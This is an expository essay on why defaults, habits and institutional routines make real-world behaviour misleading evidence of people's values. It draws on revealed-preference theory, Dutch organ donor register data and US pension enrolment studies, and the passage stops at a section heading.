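# Habit, defaults and institutional routine as obstacles to inferring values from real-world behaviour

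## How values are inferred from behaviour, and what can mislead the inference

Field data are records of what people do in ordinary life, such as purchases, registrations, journeys and case files. Economists, governments and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use them to estimate what people value. They often prefer field data to surveys because people usually have to give something up to act, but not to answer a question. These estimates depend on an assumption about how values produce behaviour. Habits, preset options and workplace procedures also produce behaviour, and the resulting records can appear to show a moral priority that nobody holds.

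Some countries register every adult as an organ donor unless they file an objection. Suppose a woman in one of these countries has never filed one. The register lists her as a donor whether she has thought the matter over and is glad that a stranger may live because of her, dislikes the idea but has put off the form for ten years, doesn't know the register exists, or assumes that the health ministry had good reasons for the rule.

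### Revealed preference and its critics

Revealed preference, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, is the method of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), he wanted to define preference in terms of choice, without referring to mental states. In the simplest version, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she picks X from a set of options that includes Y. Economists now fit a scale of value to observed choices and use it to predict others. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes this practice from the bolder claims that choices are the only evidence economics should admit and that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices. Philosophers have argued mostly about the second claim.

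In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973), an early critic, objected that choosing and preferring are different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that draws on his later work. Out of politeness, a dinner guest declines the only fruit left in the basket, an apple. She would have taken it if there had also been an orange. An observer who sees only her refusal would conclude that she does not care for apples, when her choice reflects the value she places on manners.

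Beliefs cause a separate difficulty. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that preferences determine choices only in conjunction with beliefs, so an observer cannot infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser thought she was choosing. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it to be avocado cream, and an observer concludes that Sam likes wasabi. The woman on the donor register may similarly believe that she is not on it, in which case her presence there is no evidence that she wants to be.

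Revealed preference still has defenders. Thoma and others argue that economists are often right to treat the causes of choice as a black box, because their theories then hold whatever the underlying psychology turns out to be. Beck replies that economists can keep this generality and still treat preferences as mental states, if they define preferences by their causal role. Hédoin finds that the contemporary version of the theory partly escapes Sen's critique, while Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, still calls the theory "completely untenable". Ignoring the causes of choice does little harm when forecasting how many people will be on the register next year, but it fails when someone wants to know what those people care about, because whatever put them on the register may have nothing to do with their values.

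### Reading a moral weight from a trade-off

A moral weight is how much one consideration, such as a stranger's life, counts relative to another in someone's decisions. Analysts infer it from choices in which two considerations conflict. A charity caseworker, for example, has duties to both her current clients and the applicants on the waiting list. If she will give up at most two hours with current clients to free one hour for an applicant, then an applicant's hour counts twice as much to her as a client's hour.

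The arithmetic follows the quantitative approach described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which one scores each option on each consideration, multiplies the scores by weights, and adds up the results. This makes the strong assumption that the considerations contribute independently of one another. Some philosophers also doubt that the weights exist before the decision. Robert Nozick held that people assign weights to reasons while deciding. Even apart from these two worries, the method works only if the caseworker herself chooses how to divide her time. If the office's scheduling software fills in her week and she leaves it unchanged, the two-to-one ratio may result from the software's settings rather than her values.

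### The noisy-choice model and the pull of the default

People do not choose the same thing every time, so analysts work with probabilities. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived independently at much the same formula. (Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of algorithms that work back from observed actions to the goals that would explain them.) Let D be the value of option A minus the value of option B. The probability that a person chooses A is then

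P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

The natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, equals D. When D is 0, people split evenly; when D is 1, about 73% choose A; when D is 2.2, about 90% do. In the economists' version, a person may choose deliberately, for reasons the observer cannot see, so the randomness need not be in the person.

This model does not account for defaults, which affect people's choices. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) imagine an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. When customers must opt in, 40% allow it. When they must opt out, 65% allow it. If every choice revealed a preference, the first result would mean that most customers object to the practice, and the second that most welcome it. Goldin and Reck therefore infer preferences only from the choices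 of consistent choosers, people who would pick the same option whichever was the default.

The simplest repair to the formula is to add a term k for the pull of the default. If A is the default, then

log-odds of ending up with A = D + k

Suppose that 90% of people stay with A. The odds are 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The data fit D = 2.2 with k = 0, which means that people value A much more highly than B and the default has no effect. They fit D = 0 with k = 2.2 equally well, which means that people have no preference between the two. They also fit D = −1 with k = 3.2, which means that most people would choose B if nothing were preset. A larger sample would let us estimate the sum of D and k more precisely, but it would not show how to divide that sum between them.

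Kleinberg et al. (2023) make the general point in *The Inversion Problem* that an algorithm trained on human behaviour can get better at predicting what people do without getting better at inferring what they want. To separate D from k, an analyst needs another kind of observation, such as the same choice under the opposite default. Employers' pension plans have sometimes provided such observations.

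The error also distorts estimates of moral weights. Suppose the caseworkers' software presets two hours for an existing client (A), and the alternative is one hour for an applicant (B). If the true values are D = 0 and k = 2.2, 90% leave the schedule as it is. If other evidence puts a client's hour at 2 units of value, an applicant's hour is worth 4. An analyst who leaves out k solves 2 × 2 − w = 2.2 for the value of an applicant's hour, w, gets 1.8, and reports that caseworkers care slightly less about an applicant's hour than about a client's, when they actually care twice as much.

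The size of k varies widely in practice. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students hypothetical decisions and told some of them that one option was the existing arrangement. Extrapolating from the answers, they calculated that the incumbent would win an evenly matched election by 59 to 41, which corresponds to a k of only about 0.36. They expected stronger effects outside the laboratory, and Harvard's health insurance records support this. In 1986, 9.8% of new enrollees chose the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 31% of existing enrollees, and only 3.6% of enrollees changed plans the following year. That rate would have had to be about ten times as high for existing enrollees' choices to approach those of new ones. Age explains some of the gap, since twice the rate would have been enough among the youngest employees. Some older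 employees may also have stayed because of a real preference, such as wanting to keep their doctor.

The same experiments suggest that k is not constant, because the existing arrangement swayed students less when they had a stronger preference for an option. An estimate of k from choices people hardly care about will therefore overstate the pull of the default in choices they care about a lot.

### Default, habit and institutional routine

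Inertia is the tendency to stay with the current or preset option, whatever the cause. Three of its causes are easy to confuse because they leave similar records.

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Its cause lies outside the person, in a form or law that somebody else designed. Removing the preselection also removes its influence.

A habit is an action that a person has repeated in a situation until the situation itself triggers it, with little reference to her present goals. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich at the same diner every working day for 26 years. One day he ordered chicken salad, and he ate that every working day afterwards. His thousands of lunches may reflect only two decisions, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser remark that a habit like his may rule out any real exploration of what he prefers.

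An institutional routine is a procedure that members of an organisation follow because it is the established one. Instructions, colleagues' expectations and the need to coordinate work keep it in place, so it can continue after everyone who had a view about it has left. An inquiry into the collapse of the Teton Dam in the United States found that the Bureau of Reclamation had never halted a dam once construction had started, even when safety flaws came to light. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attributed this to reluctance to abandon money already spent. A simple rule of finishing every project, or a low regard for the lives of people downstream, would also have produced the same record.

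### Four reasons for staying put

The term k stands for whatever keeps people where they are, and what their staying implies about their values depends on why they stay.

Revealed preference assumes agreement, in which the person has compared the options and likes the one she has, so D really is large. Agreement is hard to see in the data because a person satisfied with the default has no reason to act. Choices against the default are much more informative. Goldin and Reck show that if a default only ever pulls people towards itself, anyone who picks the other option must prefer it. We can therefore infer something about the values of someone who files an objection to being a donor, but not of someone who files nothing.

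Leaving a default can involve fees, paperwork and the mental effort of working out what one wants. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) models these as an "as-if cost", and a person leaves the default only if the gain exceeds that cost. If someone stays, then, the gain from leaving is no larger than the cost. A woman who knows she can leave the donor register by filling in a ten-minute form, and will not do it, cannot mind being on the register very much, but she may mind a good deal if she wrongly believes the form takes a day.

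A person who never considers the alternative would stay however much she disliked the default, so we can infer nothing about D from her staying, not even a ceiling. Inattention is also easy to mistake for a high cost of switching. Estimates of what it costs people to switch health insurance run to thousands of dollars, but Goldin and Reck cite two studies in which the figure fell to hundreds once the researchers allowed for people who were not looking. People may also know that they can switch without ever considering it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser report that when the American teachers' pension fund TIAA surveyed its members in 1986, almost all knew that they could redirect their contributions every year without charge. Only 28% had ever done so, and very few of the rest had a particular reason for leaving things alone. A quarter said that their original allocation had been a guess.

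Some people stay with a default because they read it as advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving and found that people took the default to be the policymaker's recommendation. Following it is a reasoned choice that reveals trust in whoever set the default, but much less about the person's views on organ donation or pensions, since they might have followed the opposite advice as readily. In *Default as advice?*, an online experiment with 1,076 respondents on hypothetical Dutch pension decisions, preselecting an option raised the share of respondents choosing it by 19 to 28 percentage points. Preselection still added 11 to 22 points when the implicit advice was removed, so advice explains only part of the effect.

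*Partitioning default effects* (Dinner and colleagues, 2011) reports evidence that a default changes the questions people ask themselves, and so the preferences they form. Where that happens, the default has helped to shape D, which the model cannot express because it treats D as fixed and applies k on top of it.

Even if researchers could cleanly separate D from k, they would still not know what share of k, the as-if cost, would make a person worse off if she incurred it. Goldin and Reck put this share at 1 if she correctly judges the effort involved, 0 if she never considered the matter, and somewhere in between if she overestimates the effort. Choice data can reveal how large the as-if costs are but not this share, and Goldin and Reck find it hard to imagine a convincing test that would.

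### What "endorsed" means, and why it is contested

An endorsed value is a priority the person would stand by on reflection, knowing the alternatives and how the choice came about. Philosophers also use a related but more demanding idea, the preferences someone would have after deliberating thoroughly, with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no easy way to work out these preferences.

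Behavioural economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent. They cite an experiment in which students who were given a coffee mug and asked to sell it valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but the data don't show which figure is the mistake. They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes by the chooser's own standards, such as when a household pays more than it needs to for identical electricity.

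Their criticism applies most strongly to reconstructing what a person endorses from a theory of rationality, and less to asking her. One can tell a person that a default put her on the donor register, explain how to leave, and see whether she stays. Her answer may still depend on how the question is worded, and if it changes with every rewording, she may have no settled value to find. An answer that stays the same across wordings is fair evidence of endorsement, and this inference doesn't require assuming an inner rational agent.

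### Two errors

The more familiar error is to mistake inertia for value, which in the model amounts to setting k to zero. It treats a setting chosen by a form designer or a scheduling program as the moral conviction of everyone who left it alone. A value learner, meaning an AI system that estimates what people value in order to act on it, would then defend existing arrangements on behalf of people who never chose them.

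The opposite error is to dismiss a real value as inertia, which amounts to setting D to zero. People often decide a question carefully once and then sensibly stop reopening it. Kleinberg et al. point out that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in predictable surroundings where people have had practice. Someone who returns extra change to a shopkeeper without thinking is acting from habit, but the habit may express her honesty. A procedure that makes two nurses check every dose may likewise reflect a concern for patients that the nurses would defend if asked. An analyst who strips out everything automatic will lose these values along with the inertia, and the model will fit the data as well as before.

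## Organ donor registers and people registered by default

Germany and Austria share a border and a language, but figures published in 2003 put consent to organ donation at 12% in Germany and 99.98% in Austria. Germany had an opt-in system, in which people became donors only if they signed up. Austria had an opt-out system, in which everyone was a donor unless they filed an objection. An algorithm that treated both records as choices would infer that Austrians care far more than Germans about strangers who need an organ transplant.

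The two percentages are rates of "effective consent", which is the share of people who have signed up in an opt-in country or have not objected in an opt-out country. People who do nothing are therefore counted as refusing in Germany and as agreeing in Austria. Only 12% of Germans had signed up and only 0.02% of Austrians had objected, and the figures record no decision by anyone else. Rates were also lower in opt-in countries across Europe, ranging from 4.25% in Denmark to 27.5% in the Netherlands, while the lowest rate in an opt-out country was 85.9%, in Sweden.

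Countries also differ in religion, schooling and hospitals, so a comparison between them cannot show that the default caused the gap. An online experiment from the same year provides better evidence. Its 161 participants imagined that they had just moved to a new state. Some read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, some read that residents were donors unless they opted out, and some had to choose with no default. The shares agreeing to donate were 42%, 82% and 79% respectively. Changing the preset answer took one mouse click, so effort is unlikely to explain the difference. The opt-out result did not differ reliably from the result with no default, but the opt-in result was clearly lower. In this group, then, some people did not agree to donate under the opt-in default but would have agreed if asked without one. The 79% is a baseline for separating preference from inertia.

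That baseline is only as reliable as the participants' answers, and they were agreeing to an imaginary donation in an imaginary state, which required nothing of them. To learn what silence means when the donation is real, researchers need a register that records silence separately from agreement, and a government that has asked everyone whether they want to donate.

### The Dutch register before and after 2020

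The Netherlands has added people to its organ donor register by default since 2020. Before then it had an opt-in system, and when somebody died without an entry in the register, the relatives decided. When the government set up the register in 1998, it sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of 15.8 million, but the effective consent rate did not change.

A new law took effect on 1 July 2020. The government wrote repeatedly to every adult without an entry, and anyone who still did not answer received the entry "no objection". Legally this amounts to consent. The register nevertheless stores it separately from an active yes, an active no, and entries that leave the decision to relatives or a named person. The law's official evaluation, *Evaluatie van de gewijzigde Wet op orgaandonatie* (2024), calls this combination unique. It gives the following numbers of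 adults, in millions:

| Entry | 2020 | 2021 | Change | Share of the rise in active entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.82 | 4.81 | +0.99 | 27% |
| No | 2.32 | 4.33 | +2.01 | 55% |
| Relatives or a named person decide | 0.78 | 1.47 | +0.69 | 19% |
| No objection (default) | none | 3.26 | +3.26 | |
| No entry | 7.15 | 0.30 | −6.85 | |

Active entries rose by a net 3.7 million, and more than half of that rise consisted of refusals.

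The Dutch consent rate now depends on who is counted. In 2021, 34% of adults had actively registered a yes. The figure rises to 57% with default entries included, and to 67% with people who left the decision to others. The year before, under opt-in, the rate was 27%. Measured by effective consent, which includes everyone who has not objected, willingness to donate at least doubled in a year, while active consent rose by 7 percentage points and active refusal by 14. The national statistics office (CBS) published its latest figures under the title *8.1 million adults are registered for organ donation*, a total that combines 4.78 million people who said yes with 3.33 million who said nothing.

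The Dutch refusals also make the Austrian figure harder to interpret as agreement. Under an opt-out rule, 31% of Dutch adults objected, compared with 0.02% of Austrians two decades earlier. Opinion may well differ between the countries and periods, but Dutch adults had received several letters that asked for a decision and offered "no" as an answer. Austria's near-zero objection rate probably has more to do with how few people ever faced the question than with agreement.

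### Why the new refusals do not speak for everyone who had been silent

The changes in the table are differences between two totals, so they don't show that 55% of the people who had been silent under opt-in were against donation all along. Someone who switches from yes to no lowers one total and raises another without ever having been silent. CBS's *Over 4 million people withhold consent for organ donation* reports that more than 20,000 adults went from yes to no between January 2022 and January 2024, and 6,000 went the other way. People also leave the register when they die and enter it when they turn 18.

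A larger problem is that the law changed who had a reason to act. Under opt-in, an objector could stay off the register and leave the decision to relatives, while someone who wanted to donate had to sign up to be sure of it. The new law reversed this, and the rise in refusals was a logical consequence, according to the evaluation. Refusals were already climbing before the law took effect, from 1.56 million in 2016 to 2.32 million in 2020, while consents rose only from 3.59 to 3.82 million.

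The motives of early and late registrants fit this account. *Inzichten in de groep ‘geen bezwaar’-geregistreerden* (de Jong and Gijsbers, 2022), a survey of 7,626 adults for the health ministry, found that among people who had registered before July 2020, 61% gave helping others as a reason and 14% said they did not want to be a donor. Among those who registered later, the figures were 29% and 35%. An analyst who estimated Dutch generosity from active entries alone would rate it much higher using the old register than the new one, even if nobody had changed their mind.

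An active "no" also does not directly show that someone places a low moral weight on a stranger's life. Among refusers surveyed for the evaluation, who could give several reasons, 40% said that they alone decide about their body, 33% found the idea unpleasant, 19% wanted their family to say goodbye to an intact body, 16% cited their religion or philosophy of life, and 22% said that the new law felt imposed on them. The default itself may have contributed to this last group's refusal. A model with one term for preference and one for the pull of the default does not account for people who react against the default.

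Consents are easier to interpret. Of the people who had actively registered a yes, 71% wanted to help patients who depend on a transplant, and 60% thought it was the right thing to do. But the register understates how many people say they support donation. In the same survey, 74% of the public felt positive about donating organs after death, more than twice the share who had actively registered a yes. Some of the difference comes from people registered by default, and some from how easy it is to express a positive attitude to an interviewer.

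### Few people leave the default

After the letters stopped, the number of default entries hardly changed, from 3.32 million in 2022 to 3.29 million in 2024. CBS reports that over those two years nearly 35,000 people switched from "no objection" to "no" and 16,000 to an active yes, together about 1.5% of the default registrants. During 2024 another 15,000 switched to "no", and 11,000 either consented or left the decision to someone else. CBS's provisional count for 2025 is 3.33 million default entries, 4.78 million consents, 4.33 million refusals and 1.49 million entries that leave the decision to others.

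People who changed their default registration of "no objection" chose "no" about twice as often as "yes", but they too are a selected group. Only a change to "no" alters what the law allows doctors to do. In de Jong and Gijsbers's survey, 44% of default registrants saw no point in registering a choice because they thought "no objection" meant the same as being a donor.

The low rate of movement fits contentment and inertia equally well. The total is stable despite some turnover, because people reaching adulthood replace those who die or make a choice. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the share who had made no choice rose from 36% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, and among those who did choose, the share who refused rose from 41% to 45%. Neither trend shows what the 41% who made no choice think, and finding out requires asking them.

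### Two surveys of default registrants

Two surveys of people registered by default appear to differ widely in their results. De Jong and Gijsbers's October 2021 survey included 1,050 default registrants, of whom 1,010 remained after data cleaning. Of these, 42% said the entry suited them, 28% said it did not and 30% were unsure. The official evaluation drew on an October 2023 survey of about 1,100 default registrants. It concluded that about half had no objection or saw no need to choose, and that about 5% did not want to donate but had an entry that contradicted this. Among all default registrants, 28% would be more than 900,000 people and 5% would be about 165,000.

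Much of this gap comes from differences between the questions. De Jong and Gijsbers asked whether the entry suited the respondent's wishes, after explaining that "no objection" legally means consent, that relatives must in principle accept it, that a doctor will always discuss it with them, and that donation will not go ahead if they can show that the dead person did not want it. The evaluation asked people why they had a default entry and let them tick several reasons, but the published list did not include "I do not want to be a donor". Somebody who felt that way could tick that the choice was difficult (26%), that they had not thought about it yet (19%), that they would rather not think about it (14%), or "other" (9%). The 5% presumably comes from what people wrote under "other", in which case it counts only those who volunteered an objection.

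The evaluation's "half" is also imprecise. It adds the 40% who had no objection and had deliberately not registered a choice to the 11% who thought a choice unnecessary, but people could tick both reasons. The share giving at least one of them could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 51%.

"Does not suit me" is also a much wider category than "I do not want to donate". Before showing the explanation, de Jong and Gijsbers asked whether "no objection" was the right entry, and 47% said it was, 29% did not know, and 24% said it was not. That 24% consisted of 12% who would rather have had a "no", 9% who wanted their family to decide and 3% who wanted an active yes. The evaluation's 5% should therefore be compared with the 12%, which reduces the disagreement from 23 percentage points to 7. Only about 1% of default registrants moved to "no" in two years, so departures from the default between the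 surveys could not account for the remaining gap, but an explicit option to say "no" easily could.

Although their methods differ, the surveys agree reasonably well that between two fifths and half of default registrants are content, and that perhaps one in twenty to one in eight would rather refuse. Most of the others have no settled view, want somebody else to decide, or would rather avoid the subject.

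De Jong and Gijsbers's design also comes close to a test of endorsement, because people answered again after learning what the entry does. The share of default registrants who said it suited them fell from 47% to 42%, and the share who said it did not rose from 24% to 28%. These shifts are small, although individuals may have switched in both directions and the second question was worded differently. The 42% is made up of 34% who had left the entry in place on purpose and 8% who had never made a deliberate choice but found on reading the explanation that they liked the result. The silence of the 8% was not evidence of their view, but the 34% are the best evidence in the Dutch data that silence can express a value.

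### What people thought their silence meant

Ignorance of the default explains little of why people don't register a choice. In de Jong and Gijsbers's survey, 89% of default registrants knew that making no choice would lead to "no objection". Their reasons for not choosing included not having got round to registering (37%), not having thought about it properly (35%) and not wanting to make a choice at all (30%). About half felt that a recorded decision would be final, though anyone can change an entry at any time.

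Many people misunderstood what the entry does. A third believed that "no objection" leaves the decision to the relatives, which was the old rule for people without an entry, and 28% said this was why they had made no choice. They stayed silent deliberately, but more out of trust in their family than a wish to donate. Like Sam, who mistook his wasabi for avocado cream, they acted on a false belief.

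The researchers also held twelve 45-minute interviews with people who disagreed with the consequences of their entry. Nearly all of them started to reconsider when they learned that their family would have to show that they had not wanted to donate. Several planned to write a letter or text their relatives as proof. It did not occur to them that they could change the entry to "no". People could therefore object strongly to being registered and still leave their entry unchanged.

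Stated intentions were a poor guide to later behaviour. Of the people who said the entry was wrong for them, 56% expected to register a choice, 15% of them "certainly". If 12% of all default registrants, about 400,000 people, would have preferred a "no", few of them acted on it, since only 35,000 changed their entry to "no" in the two years from January 2022. Some may have cared too little to bother and some may have forgotten once the questionnaire was closed, but the register data don't show which.

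Both surveys probably miss the people whose failure to register a choice reveals least about their values. Only 13% of de Jong and Gijsbers's respondents reported having made no choice, compared with 25% in the register. De Jong and Gijsbers suspect that people with poor Dutch or limited computer skills, who rarely join online panels, are more likely to have a default entry. Some respondents may also have misremembered registering. Among the 257 default registrants who had trouble understanding official or medical information, 29% had not realised that they should already have made a choice, compared with 12% overall.

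Origin raises a similar concern. CBS reports that in 2025, 37% of adults of non-Dutch origin had a default entry, compared with 22% of those of Dutch origin. Among adults who had made a choice by 2024, 64% of those of non-Dutch origin had refused, compared with 34% of those of Dutch origin. Health professionals told the evaluators that people with a non-Western background ran an extra risk of being registered against their wishes. The register data partly contradict this. In 2022, 82% of people with a Moroccan background had made an active choice, slightly more than people with no migration background, though only 57% of people with a Dutch Caribbean background had done so. Objectors may be more likely to have already made a choice, so people registered by default cannot be assumed to share the views of those who chose. Still, a single national error rate could hide large differences between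 groups.

### How doctors and relatives treat a default entry

A register entry has practical consequences only when a patient is dying in circumstances that make donation possible. Dutch law then treats "yes" and "no objection" the same. Relatives do not have to agree to the donation, but they can argue that the entry does not match what the patient wanted. The law does not specify what would make that argument convincing. Under the professional guidelines, doctors also do not go ahead if relatives have serious objections of their own, or if there are no relatives.

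In practice, doctors treat the two entries differently. The evaluation found that with a "no objection" entry, they almost always follow the relatives' wishes. Most relatives assume that they may or must decide, and doctors are reluctant to argue points of law with a grieving family. An active yes makes the conversation easier, especially when the patient had discussed it at home. Relatives are usually keen to carry it out, but doctors often give way if they object. After an active no, doctors only inform the relatives. This evidence comes from interviews and group discussions with professionals and from four relatives who had been through such a conversation, so it shows how people reason at the bedside but not how often families block a donation.

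People with no stake in the outcome also discount default entries. In three experiments, American and European participants judged, as third parties, how likely it was that a dead person on the donor register had truly wished to donate. Each participant read about one of four legal systems: opt-in, opt-out, mandated choice (everyone has to answer) or mandatory donation (nobody has a say). Participants inferred a stronger wish under opt-in and mandated choice than under opt-out and mandatory donation. This held whether their own country had opt-in or opt-out, so familiarity with a system did not lead them to treat its entries as stronger evidence of a wish to donate.

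The Dutch surveys suggest that this caution is partly justified. Roughly half of the people registered by default seem to have been content to donate, so a default entry is far weaker evidence of willingness than a yes. But relatives who take it as a sign that the person was opposed are likely to be wrong, since only between 5% and 12% of default registrants appear to have preferred a refusal.

Doctors who let relatives decide may even be following the wishes of some patients, namely the 28% who had stayed silent because they expected their family to have the final word. But although participants in De Jong and Gijsbers's interviews at first liked the idea of leaving the decision to their family, most no longer did once they pictured relatives having to make it in the first hours of grief.

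### From registered consent to actual donors

Comparisons find more donors in countries with opt-out than in countries with opt-in, but the difference is much smaller than the one in the registers. If silence were full consent, opt-out countries should have far more donors. An analysis of donations from 1991 to 2001, which controlled for transplant facilities, education and religion, found 14.1 donors per million inhabitants under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out, a difference of about 16%. Another, which covered only 1999 and included more of Eastern Europe, found 10.8 and 16.9, a difference of 56%. The result evidently depends heavily on the choice of countries. Even the larger estimate is modest compared with the gap in effective consent rates, which differ several times over.

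Neither comparison shows what would happen if a country switched to opt-out, because countries that adopt it may also organise donation better or talk to families differently. Spain, which many regard as the leader in organ donation, has an opt-out law, but relatives can always veto a donation, and their consent and needs are central to the procedure. The evaluation concludes that international comparisons offer no firm evidence that opt-out itself produces more donors.

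Following one country over time removes the fixed differences between countries, but not the effects of other changes during the same period. The Netherlands had 235 deceased organ donors in 2016, 273 in 2018, 250 in 2019 and 292 in 2023. The 2023 figure is 24% above that of 2016, 17% above 2019 and 7% above 2018. The advisers who first proposed the system had expected it to bring 15% more transplants from deceased donors, so whether it met expectations depends largely on the starting year. Donor numbers also rose by 38 between 2016 and 2018, before the default changed. Since then hospitals have relaxed their criteria and improved their techniques, and the COVID-19 pandemic took up intensive care beds. The evaluators judged it too early to say what the law had contributed.

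There is also a reason to doubt that the effect must be positive. Under the old rule, relatives decided for anyone without an entry. Let r be the share of such cases in which they would agree. The new law led many of these people to choose for themselves. If the net changes in the register roughly reflect their choices, 27% said yes, 55% said no and 19% left the decision to others. The share of this group that ends in consent has then gone from r to

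0.27 + 0.19r

The two are equal when r is about one third. If relatives would have agreed in half of all cases, consent in this group falls from 50% to about 37%. If they would have agreed in a fifth, it rises from 20% to about 31%. Among the people who stayed silent, little changes as long as doctors keep following the relatives' wishes. The calculation assumes that families respect every active yes and that all these people are equally likely to die in circumstances that allow donation, so it shows only the possible direction of the effect. A law that encourages people to choose can reduce the number of donors while bringing the register closer to what people want.

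The law may also have worked by prompting people to discuss donation, a benefit that does not depend on treating silence as consent. Of the people who made their choice in 2020 or later, 47% said the change had led them to discuss donation with those close to them, and relatives find the decision easier when they know what the patient wanted.

### When a default serves people's own judgement

A common defence of defaults is that a good one gives people what they would have chosen. For people with a settled preference, counting errors shows how well a default meets this standard. Among 100 Dutch default registrants, judged by the answers they gave before reading the explanation, treating silence as consent is right for the 47 who were content and wrong for the 12 who would rather have refused. Treating it as refusal is right for the 12 and wrong for the 47. The 3 who wanted an active yes slightly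 strengthen the case for treating silence as consent. The old Dutch rule best suited the 9 who wanted their family to decide.

Counting errors in this way favours opt-out by about four to one, but it treats both errors as equally bad. Someone who believes that using a person's organs against her will is a grave wrong may think one such case outweighs several missed donors, while someone who thinks first of the patients will note that a Dutch donor provides 3.4 organs on average. Neither the error count nor the register can settle that disagreement.

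The standard is harder to apply to the 29 who did not know whether the entry was right for them, because they may have no prior judgement for a default to follow. Since a default can shape the preferences people form, they may come to approve of whichever default they get. Their later satisfaction would then support opt-in in one country and opt-out in another. A government can still defend its default to these people by saying that transplants save lives, but it is then acting on its own judgement about what matters and cannot present their silence as support for that judgement.

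Requiring everyone to choose could avoid reliance on a default. The evaluation found that 41% of Dutch adults would prefer this to the present system, 25% would like it less and 26% did not mind either way. One interviewee objected that people are more likely to say no when forced to decide. Some people may also still not give a yes or no. When the US state of Virginia required residents to choose, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided.

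## Pension enrolment and the separation of preference from inertia

Employers' pension plans allow a cleaner test of a default than comparisons between countries do. A company that changes its default often does so only for people hired after a certain date. People hired shortly before and shortly after that date tend to be similar, and payroll records show what each does with real money. Pension plans therefore became the main setting for studying how to separate preference from inertia.

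Most of the research concerns the American 401(k), a retirement account into which an employee pays a percentage of her salary. Employers often add a matching contribution, although at some companies she can keep it only if she stays for a few years. Under opt-in enrolment, a new employee contributes nothing until she signs up. Under automatic enrolment, she contributes at a preset rate unless she declines.

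### Two defaults at one company

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that introduced automatic enrolment in its pension plan in April 1998. In the version of the data that Goldin and Reck later analysed, 49% of employees hired under opt-in joined the plan, compared with 86% of those hired under automatic enrolment. Anyone who took these choices at face value would conclude that employees hired after the change cared much more about saving for retirement than those hired before it.

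The preset contribution rate and investment fund also affected what people did. The company enrolled people at 3% of salary, and a substantial fraction kept both that rate and the preset fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked. Staying at 3% cost them money, because the employer added 50 cents for every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of salary. Someone earning $40,000 received $600 a year from the employer at the preset rate and could have received $1,200.

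Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that advice played much of a role here, since employees hired under the old rule did not move their own contributions to 3%, as they might have if they had thought the company was recommending it. This evidence is indirect, because those employees may never have noticed what the company was offering new hires.

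Defaults also have large effects on other kinds of saving. In *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings*, Berk, Choi and colleagues (2024) report on a British employer that switched new staff from opt-in to automatic payments into a short-term savings account. After 18 months in the job, staff hired under the automatic system had a participation rate 48 percentage points higher than those hired under opt-in, and their average balances were £193 higher.

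### Requiring everyone to choose

Neither the 49% nor the 86% is a neutral measure, because each comes from a system with a preset answer. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes a company that had unintentionally done without one. Until November 1997, this large financial services firm told new full-time employees to return, within 30 days, a form stating whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. The form came with others that the law required, and only 5% of employees failed to return it. The firm then moved enrolment to a telephone line that employees could ring at any time. It wanted a more convenient system and did not foresee that many people would put off the decision.

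Carroll and colleagues compared 2,231 employees hired in the first seven months of 1997, who had to choose whether to enrol, with 2,349 hired in the same months of 1998, who did not have to. After three months, 69% of the 1997 group and 41% of the 1998 group had enrolled. In the noisy-choice model, this difference corresponds to a pull of about 1.2 towards staying out.

The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half, as more of the 1998 group signed up. That group took 30 months to reach the enrolment rate that the 1997 group had reached in three months. Much of the early gap therefore came from people who had not got round to joining, and an analyst who looked only at the first few months would have mistaken their delay for a decision not to join.

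The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of active choice. When the firm introduced the telephone line, it also added loans, new investment funds and more frequent statements. These should have made the plan more attractive, in which case the true effect of active choice is larger than the estimate. Carroll and colleagues also could not separate that effect from any effect of abandoning paper forms. The 1997 group believed that anyone who missed the 30-day window would have to wait until January, which may have hurried some of them into joining. But if that were the whole explanation, the two groups would have had the same enrolment rate after a year.

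An active-choice design removes the preset option but introduces a deadline, and people in a hurry may answer carelessly. Carroll and colleagues looked for signs of this in employees' contribution rates. After allowing for age, pay, sex and marital status, rates varied less among employees who faced the deadline than among those who had 30 months to decide, so the deadline does not seem to have produced haphazard answers. They acknowledge that the smaller variation could instead reflect less thought, since people who think harder about their own circumstances may choose more varied rates.

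Active choice is also a poor guide to preferences when people know too little to have formed any. Carroll and colleagues think active choice is better suited to deciding how much to save than to choosing funds, for which they would keep a clear default.

### Consistent choosers

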